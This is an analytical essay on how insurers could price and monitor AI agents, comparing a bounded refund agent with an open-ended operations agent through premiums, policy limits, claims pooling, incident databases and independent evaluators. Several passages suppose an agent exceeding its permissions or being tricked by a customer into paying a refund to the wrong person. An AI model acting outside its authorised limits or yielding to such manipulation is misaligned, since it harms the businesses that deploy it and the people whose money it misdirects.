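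*U*(*W* − *rL*) ≥ (1 − *r*) *U*(*W* − *pC*) + *r* *U*(*W* − *L* + (1 − *p*)*C*)

The left side is a risky customer's position with full cover. The right side is the same customer's average position with the cheap contract, where the first term is the case without a loss and the second is the case with one.

This example uses the earlier chances of 1% and 3%, a loss of $200,000 and no expenses. It assumes that each owner has $500,000 and a logarithmic *U*, so losing a given percentage of wealth always lowers *U* by the same amount. The cheap contract can then provide only about $45,000 of cover, and the refund shop would have to bear the other $155,000 or so of a loss itself. The riskier customer is fully covered, but the safer one can't buy enough insurance, even though it pays a fair price per dollar of cover.

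The arrangement can also collapse if risky customers are rare. A rival can then offer everyone a single policy with more cover at a slightly higher rate, which safe customers will prefer. That policy in turn loses its safe customers to a cheaper one with less cover, so no set of contracts lasts. With these figures, this happens when fewer than about one customer in ten has an operations agent. Trout and colleagues think most deployments are still narrow, so the real market could be below that threshold.

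An insurer of AI agents has a better option, because it can restrict the kind of loss it covers instead of the amount. It could sell a declared-task policy, which applies only while the agent does a job named in the contract, alongside a broad policy that covers whatever the agent does. Suppose that 95% of the refund agent's expected loss arises from settling refund requests, but only 10% of the operations agent's does. With expenses still left out, the two policies compare as follows:

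| | Declared-task policy, costing $1,900 | Broad policy, costing $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims paid to the refund shop | $1,900 | $2,000 |
| Expected claims paid to the operations shop | $600 | $6,000 |

The refund shop saves $4,100 by giving up $100 of expected claims. The operations shop would save the same amount but give up $5,400, so it buys the broad policy. The refund shop now has nearly full cover, which it couldn't get in the original model.

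This arrangement also saves money on inspections, because the insurer can wait for a claim before checking what the agent was doing. If an investigation costs $20,000 and 1% of refund shops make a claim each year, investigations cost an average of $200 a policy, compared with $1,000 a policy for inspecting every agent in the earlier example.

The insurer still has to guess the price of the broad policy, but a wrong guess no longer affects what the refund shops pay. If the insurer sets that price at $12,000 out of caution, some operations shops may go without insurance, but the refund shops still pay $1,900.

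The Insuraviews presenters expect AI exclusions to split into blanket exclusions and those that restore cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and an auditor can check.

### Problems with a declared task

A policy that is void outside the declared task does not cover the refund agent's worst losses. In an earlier example, the agent's limits might fail and cause a loss of $500,000. If the chance of that is 0.5% a year, such failures add $2,500 to the shop's expected annual loss, and everything else adds $1,990. An agent acting outside its limits is, almost by definition, no longer doing its declared task, so the policy would exclude more than half of the expected loss. A shop might think its policy is cheap because a bounded agent is safe, but the policy would cover only the losses that the limits already keep small.

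The insurer could instead make cover depend on what the shop has authorised. The policy would pay if the agent exceeded its permissions without the shop's consent, but not if the manager had granted it new ones. This is fairer to the refund shop, and the settings are easier to check than what an agent was trying to do. But the premium then has to reflect the chance that the limits fail, which is unknown.

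Even an ordinary mistake can lead to a dispute. Suppose a customer tricks the refund agent into sending them the refund for a stranger's order. The shop would say the agent was settling a refund request, and the insurer might reply that no genuine request existed. A contract that names the covered actions and losses, such as any refund the payment service releases in error, would leave less to argue about than one that names a purpose.

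Many customers will also widen the task after buying the policy, often without meaning to cheat. The refund shop might let its agent email couriers about missing parcels in March, then pay the couriers' invoices in July. Each change is reasonable, but by autumn the shop is running something close to an operations agent on a policy written for a refund agent. If the shop's expected loss rises from an annual rate of $2,000 to $6,000 halfway through the year, the insurer's expected claims for that year double to $4,000.

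The insurer could cancel all cover when the task changes, but then an unrelated email permission would end the shop's protection against wrong refunds. It could refuse to cover only the losses that the new permission caused, though this requires working out the cause of each loss. Or it could require notice and charge more from the date of the change, which is the mildest remedy and depends most on honest reporting. Cowbell plans to collect telemetry from customers' AI systems partly to detect when an assistant gains the ability to act on its own. The contract should also cover how to handle changes the shop didn't make, such as an update to the model.

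Some businesses will choose the wrong policy despite the risk of a refused claim. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they're insured. An operations shop that needs only the certificate therefore has a reason to buy the cheapest policy, even one that would probably never pay. If 35% of each premium goes to the insurer's expenses and profit, the declared-task policy costs about $2,920 and the broad one $9,230. By choosing the declared-task policy, the shop would save $6,310 and give up $5,400 in expected claims, so an owner who cared only about averages would choose it. Clients who asked for proof of insurance would then be unprotected, unless they read the terms.

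### What a limit leaves out of the premium

Insurers also restrict cover with a limit, so the premium reflects only the part of each loss that falls within it. An insurer with a $2 million limit would pay $2 million for a $100 million disaster and sets its premium accordingly. Raising the limit by one dollar raises expected claims by one dollar times the chance that a loss exceeds the limit. If open-ended agents are more likely to cause such losses, premiums at any limit leave out part of the difference in risk between the two shops.

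Suppose that, besides ordinary claims, the operations agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and the refund agent has a one-in-100,000 chance. Those chances are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The table shows expected claims, before expenses, at different policy limits.

| Limit | Refund agent | Operations agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $2,002 | $6,200 | 3.1 |
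| $2 million | $2,020 | $8,000 | 4.0 |
| $25 million | $2,250 | $31,000 | 13.8 |
| $50 million | $2,500 | $56,000 | 22.4 |
| None | $3,000 | $106,000 | 35.3 |

A small shop would probably buy one of the lower limits. With a $2 million limit, an insurer that priced both agents perfectly would charge the operations shop only four times as much, even though its agent's expected harm is 35 times as great. Excluding failures at the model provider, which Trout and colleagues recommend for now, has a similar effect.

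The shop can recover little of the remaining loss from its model provider if the contract resembles OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS says cap the company's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The shop bears anything above that cap until its money runs out, and the people it harmed bear what is left. An uninsured loss of either $2 million or $100 million would bankrupt an owner with $500,000, so neither the premium nor the fear of bankruptcy gives that owner much extra reason to avoid the larger loss.

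### Would a higher premium change the choice of agent?

Insurance would lead a shop to choose a bounded agent only if the saving on premiums exceeded the extra value the shop gets from an open-ended one. The second shop in an earlier example put that extra value at $4,000 a year, so a saving of $6,150 was enough. If the insurer could justify only a 40% surcharge, the most that inspections have supported at nuclear plants, the saving would be about $1,230 and the shop would keep its open-ended operations agent.

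An agent that does the work of half an employee might be worth $20,000 a year more than its bounded replacement. Even the threefold difference in premium would not exceed that. The difference between premiums based on the last table would, but only at high limits. After expenses, choosing the refund agent's design would save about $9,200 at a $2 million limit and about $44,200 at a $25 million limit.

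In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. People often overstate what they would pay, but a surcharge of that size seems unlikely to change many decisions about which agent to use. Worry about losses may matter more. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted slowing their adoption of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions.

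That worry can create some of the incentive that a risk-based premium would. If an insurer excluded AI altogether, the second shop would bear an expected loss of $6,000 a year, or $2,000 if it switched to an agent like the first shop's. Switching would therefore reduce its expected loss by $4,000 a year, whereas a flat premium that covered both agents would give it no financial reason to switch. But the shop would have to estimate those losses itself, with even less information than the insurer has, and would have no protection if it guessed wrong.

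Conditions on cover could change behaviour more reliably than a modest surcharge. An insurer might agree to cover the operations agent only if a person approves every payment above $10,000. Because this condition directly reduces the largest mistaken payments, the insurer wouldn't need to know whether the agent is three or thirty times as risky as a refund agent. The shop would probably add the approval step if a client worth $50,000 a year insisted on proof of that cover, even though a $1,230 surcharge would not have persuaded it to change anything.

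## The missing information and who could supply it

An insurer can cap payments or exclude losses without knowing how much riskier the operations agent is. To charge for the difference, it needs claims sorted by whether the agent was bounded or open-ended, and underwriters seldom ask for the facts needed to sort them. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that underwriters collect little data on how their customers use AI.

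### The smallest useful record

Suppose an insurer records a claim in which an agent running on a leading model accepted a forged invoice and paid a fraudster $80,000. The entry covers the main fields of the shared database that Trout and colleagues propose, but an underwriter couldn't use it to compare bounded and open-ended agents because it doesn't show which kind was involved. The agent might have been an open-ended one like the second shop's, or a bounded one that only pays invoices, up to $100,000.

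Adding the agent's permissions would show which class it belongs to but wouldn't give a loss rate, which also depends on how many payments agents in that class made. An $80,000 loss works out at $80 a payment if open-ended agents made 1,000 payments in the period, but 8 cents if they made a million. The count has to include payments by agents that never caused a claim, so the insurer needs regular figures from all its customers. The table shows the smallest record that would provide both the class and the rate.

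| Item | Entry for this claim | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and permissions on the day of the loss | Reduce customer losses; email, databases and payments of any size | To put the claim in the right class |
| Exposure | 400 payments that month, with a similar count for every insured agent | To turn claims into a rate |
| Model version | Name and release date | To compare agents on the same model |
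| Cause | Forged invoice; no limit failed | To find out whether a limit would have prevented the loss |
| Cost | $80,000, of which the insurer paid $78,000 | To count losses that the policy didn't cover |
| Near misses | Two forged invoices that staff stopped during the year | To learn from events that are more common than claims |

Trout and colleagues' list could include forensic evidence, such as logs of an agent's tool calls. An investigator could use these logs to reconstruct some of the agent's permissions, but they record only the tools the agent used. If someone had given the refund agent access to the whole payment system by mistake, its log might still show only small refunds.

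A longer form also takes more work to fill in. Reviewers of the paper warned that detailed reporting could burden businesses, because agents are used in so many industries. Trout and colleagues suggest recording general kinds of agent failure without industry detail. Such a form could still record permissions, since the largest payment an agent can make without approval means the same thing in a shop as in a hospital.

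Near misses could add a lot of data. With only the 31 claims in the earlier comparison, the ratio between the two claim rates could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.7. If shops also reported nine near misses for every claim, the insurer would have 310 events, and the range would narrow to about 2.3 to 3.9. This works only if shops detect the same share of near misses in both classes. Software can log every refund that the $200 cap blocks, but a person has to notice a forged invoice. A simple count might therefore make the refund agent look like the more dangerous of the two.

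### Pooling insurers' claims

Insurers already know what they paid on each claim, and pooling their records would give them enough claims to compare. An insurer that covers 400 shops using each kind of agent would fall well short of the about 1,630 of each it might need to detect a threefold difference, but five such insurers could reach that number together.

Most of the expense would come from establishing the cause of each loss. If each investigation costs $20,000, as assumed earlier, this averages $200 a year for each refund policy and $600 for each operations policy. Insurers would investigate many large claims anyway, so the extra cost of pooling should be lower.

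The main resistance would come from insurers that think their own data give them an advantage. According to Trout and colleagues, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the sharing of claims data from US antitrust law. Major cyber insurers nevertheless waited until 2021 to set up CyberAcuView, a company that combines and analyses their data. Trout and colleagues think secrecy is less valuable with AI because the data go out of date so quickly. That is a good reason to share, but it also means a pool that takes a year to publish its results would do little to help pricing.

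Some major brokers have begun to gather AI incident data. Regulators could also require insurers to report on their AI business. Trout and colleagues propose that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators coordinate, add an AI supplement to insurers' annual reports, as it did for cyber insurance. Insurers would report how many policies expressly cover AI, the premiums they collected and their loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums). These data would show whether AI cover as a whole was profitable, but insurers would have to report bounded and open-ended agents separately to allow a comparison between them.

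CSIS wants the NAIC to convene a working group to map which AI losses American businesses can insure, and to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each line of business covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. Lloyd's imposed a similar requirement for cyber risk from 2019. These measures would reduce silent cover and at least let insurers identify their AI claims. The NAIC's existing AI bulletin, from December 2023, concerns insurers' own use of AI and doesn't collect data on customers' agents.

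### A public incident database

A public database could cover uninsured businesses and near misses that never lead to a claim. CSIS proposes one run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Businesses would report routine incidents voluntarily, and a new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

The voluntary part would be modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year. NASA removes identifying details, and filing a report gives some protection against penalties. The second shop might file a report under similar terms after its manager stopped a forged invoice, because reporting would take little effort and couldn't embarrass the shop.

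Anonymous reports would show how open-ended agents go wrong, but not how often. If the database received 200 reports about operations agents and 100 about refund agents, the difference might reflect the number of agents, their workload or their owners' willingness to report. NIST could ask each business to report its agent's monthly payments in broad bands, which would preserve anonymity. NIST would still need to estimate payments separately for the businesses that reported nothing.

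CSIS calls the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and argues that AI incidents are safer to disclose than cyber incidents. A report of an unpatched security flaw helps attackers, while a report that an agent approved a fraudulent invoice mostly doesn't. The argument is less convincing when someone tricked the agent, since a detailed account of a message that won a false refund could help others copy it.

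Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, so they also want mandatory reports of severe incidents. Illinois passed such a law in July 2026, giving developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. It would not cover the second shop's claim, because the shop isn't a developer and an $80,000 fraud isn't a critical safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of that data will go only to regulators. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

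### Independent evaluators

An evaluator can check an agent's permissions directly and test whether its limits hold. Cyber insurers can learn something about a customer's security by scanning its network from outside. Proeve explains in Insurance Thought Leadership that this wouldn't work for agents, because an outsider can't tell from a public chatbot what authority it has, what its approval thresholds are or what happens when it makes a wrong decision. The evaluator has to examine the agent from inside the business, which for a business as small as the refund shop is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $2,000 a year.

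Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in Britain alone offer to assess AI systems, but few if any hold certificates from the national accreditation service. The standards these firms might use differ in how they treat testing. Of the four that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1, which their lead author's employer publishes, requires a system to reach set scores in tests. Two others require tests without setting a score, and NIST's framework only recommends testing. To price the risk, an insurer would need the scores themselves and the list of permissions.

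CSIS supports licensing evaluators as "independent verification organizations". Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 allowing the state to license up to five in a pilot that begins in July 2027. Businesses can choose to have a deployment verified, and the verification carries some weight as evidence if someone sues. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a business with a verified system isn't liable for the harms the verification covers. It was still in committee in early August 2026.

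A draft federal bill from June 2026 would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier, and would give the agency that licenses verifiers $100 million a year. Illinois and New York also require audits of developers. These audits could improve the model that both shops rent, but they wouldn't help an insurer distinguish between the shops. Connecticut's pilot is more useful for this because it covers individual deployments.

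The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. Proeve, by contrast, cites rating agencies as a model of a trusted go-between. CSIS, whose paper was funded by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier idea, replies that verifiers would need a state licence and couldn't own shares in the companies they check. These rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still depend on fees from those companies. CSIS's better answer is that an insurer loses money if it trusts a careless verifier, and can refuse that verifier's reports.

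### Model providers' usage data

The companies that supply the models are best placed to measure exposure. They know which model version a customer uses, how much they use it, and which tools their agent requests. Trout and colleagues add that a provider could report whether a customer has turned off content filters, how often the provider's own safeguards block a request, and how the customer structures the agent's standing instructions. Because the market is concentrated, agreements with a few providers could cover most of it.

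A provider could see that the refund agent requests one kind of payment hundreds of times a day, while the operations agent uses dozens of tools in changing combinations. It could also use software to grade how broad each customer's instructions are without showing the insurer the text. No other supplier of information could apply the same measure of open-endedness to thousands of businesses.

The provider would miss other facts that affect the price. The $200 cap is in the shop's payment service, so the provider would see the agent's refund request but might not see the service reject it. It also wouldn't know how much a mistake cost. An insurer would have to match the provider's usage data to its own claims for each customer, with that customer's consent.

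Collecting the data should cost little per shop once the systems exist. But shops have reasons to keep their logs private, and providers may hesitate to release figures that link their models to losses. Cyber insurers already receive security data from the large cloud companies. Trout and colleagues expect similar arrangements for AI to come in a second stage, after insurers have learned from a period of frequent audits which data to ask for.

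### Did earlier data collection measure differences in risk?

Insurers have helped make several dangerous technologies safer, often with impressive results. For pricing, it matters whether insurers measured how much risk differed between customers or only raised the standard everyone had to meet.

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was causing a new kind of fire. Products either pass or fail its standards. In 1996 it introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. Government engineers thought the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. These figures don't separate homes with the device from homes without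 it, so they can't show how much safer the device makes a home.

The US fire-protection schedule, which grew out of one from 1915, comes closer to what the two shops need, because property insurers use its scores to charge different prices in different communities. In support of such schedules, Trout and colleagues cite a finding that up-to-date building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. This supports the codes but doesn't show how much fire losses differ between a town that scores 50 and one that scores 90. An insurer could score the operations agent in the same way, but would still have to find out how much expected losses change with each point.

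Anaesthesia is the best example of pooling claims data. After American malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to study confidential claims together. They used what they learned to develop safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted them. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major reason for the fall, though other advances in medicine probably helped.

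The project shows how much insurers can learn from the causes of claims. Death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s, and anyone can calculate those shares without knowing how many operations took place. Comparing safer and riskier anaesthetists, however, requires the number of patients each group treated. Trout and colleagues report the discount but no such comparison. The precedent therefore supports pooling claims to prevent losses, and a discount of up to 25% for doing so, more than it supports a threefold difference in price.

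Car safety researchers found that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that insurers' crash ratings encouraged. Researchers could make this comparison because they knew each car's model year and could count rollovers that injured nobody. To compare bounded and open-ended agents in the same way, they would need a record of each agent's permissions and a count of runs that went well.

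### The warning from cyber insurance

Cyber insurers tried to measure differences between customers by asking them questions. Proeve recalls in Insurance Thought Leadership that many applicants claimed to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but half the time they hadn't set it up properly. That figure is one practitioner's impression, but insurers did start checking such answers independently after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

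Similar errors would make the two classes of agent look much more alike than they are. Suppose the true claim rates are 1% and 3%, but a fifth of the shops in each class describe their agents' permissions wrongly and are put in the other class. The apparent rates would be 1.4% and 2.6%, so a threefold difference would look less than twofold. The insurer would also need about 2,180 policy-years in each class to detect the difference, compared with 780 if every answer were correct. Insurers are willing to price on security features, since they offer discounts of up to 25% for good cyber security, but an unverified answer is weak support for any discount.

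Sceptics doubt that cyber insurance did much to improve security. Underwriters found it hard to insist on precautions when a rival would sell the same cover without them. Insurance may even encourage crime if attackers expect insured businesses to pay ransoms. CSIS counts Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff among the sharpest academic sceptics of insurance as a regulator of AI. From their study of the cyber market, they conclude that regulators should require standardised AI incident data instead of waiting for insurers to produce it.

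Trout and colleagues reply that some cyber insurers do much better than others. Among the 20 largest US groups, the quartile with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware wave. They take this as a sign that careful underwriting and advice to customers reduce claims.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because ranking insurers by their results always produces one. If 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied by luck with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five and worst five would typically differ by about 53 points. A small insurer's loss ratio could vary by roughly that much if it averaged 50%, the insurer had about 130 claims a year, and the standard deviation of claim sizes was five times their mean. With 1,000 claims, the loss ratio's standard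 deviation would be about 8 points, so luck probably can't explain the whole gap if most of the 20 insurers were that large.

The wider gap between insurers' loss ratios in 2020 doesn't prove that they differed in skill either. If every insurer's claims rose by 40% while premiums stayed the same, a gap of 53 points would grow to 74 without any change in their relative skill. An insurer can also have a low loss ratio because it charges more. If two insurers have equally secure customers and each pays $600,000 in claims, but one collects $1 million in premiums and the other $1.5 million, their loss ratios are 60% and 40%. Loss ratios also depend on the mix of customers, since ransomware hits some industries more than others.

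A better test would be whether the same insurers do best year after year. If results were pure luck, an insurer in the best quarter one year would have a one-in-four chance of being there the next. Trout and colleagues name two specialists, Beazley and Corvus, that combine low loss ratios with extensive help for customers, but two successes can't show how often such help works.

Their other evidence is a survey of German businesses, in which losses to insured companies rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insured losses therefore roughly halved relative to losses across the economy. Either insurers made their customers safer, or safer companies were more likely to buy insurance and to be accepted for it. The sceptics' case depends on which explanation is right. Either would be enough for an insurer that only wants to set two prices, because under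 both, insurers would have some ability to tell good risks from bad ones.

### Which facts would help most?

Verified permissions and exposure counts would together narrow the insurer's uncertainty most. The insurer needs both to calculate any ratio between the classes. It could then find out whether the operations agent is riskier and begin to estimate by how much. Evaluators could verify the permissions, and model providers could supply the exposure counts.

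The second thing insurers need to know is the cause of each loss, especially whether one of the agent's limits failed. In the earlier example, the refund agent was the cheaper risk only if the chance of its limits failing in a given year was below about 0.8%. About 375 policy-years without a failure would establish that with 95% confidence. With 3,000, the insurer could put the chance below 0.1% and the refund agent's expected loss below $2,500. A pool of insurers could collect that much data fairly quickly, but the shops would have to use separate payment software, because 375 shops that rely on one supplier's limits provide little more evidence than one shop does.

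Near misses rank third and could narrow the ratio to between 2.3 and 3.9, but only if insurers fix uneven reporting. The full cost of each loss, including the part above the policy limit, ranks fourth. It matters greatly for the operations agent, but large losses are so rare that the records would take years to become useful. The model version is the easiest item to collect but does the least to narrow the gap today. It will become useful later, when an insurer needs to know which of its old claims still apply.

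Some of the uncertainty would remain even if every insurer, shop and provider shared all its data. Insurers would learn almost nothing from a larger pool about how often shared models fail. The largest losses that involve only one agent at a time are nearly as hard to estimate. If one operations agent in 100,000 caused a $100 million loss each year, that would add $1,000 to each agent's expected annual loss, yet such a loss would occur only about once every 61 years in a pool of 1,630 agents. There is also no claims data on a model before its release.
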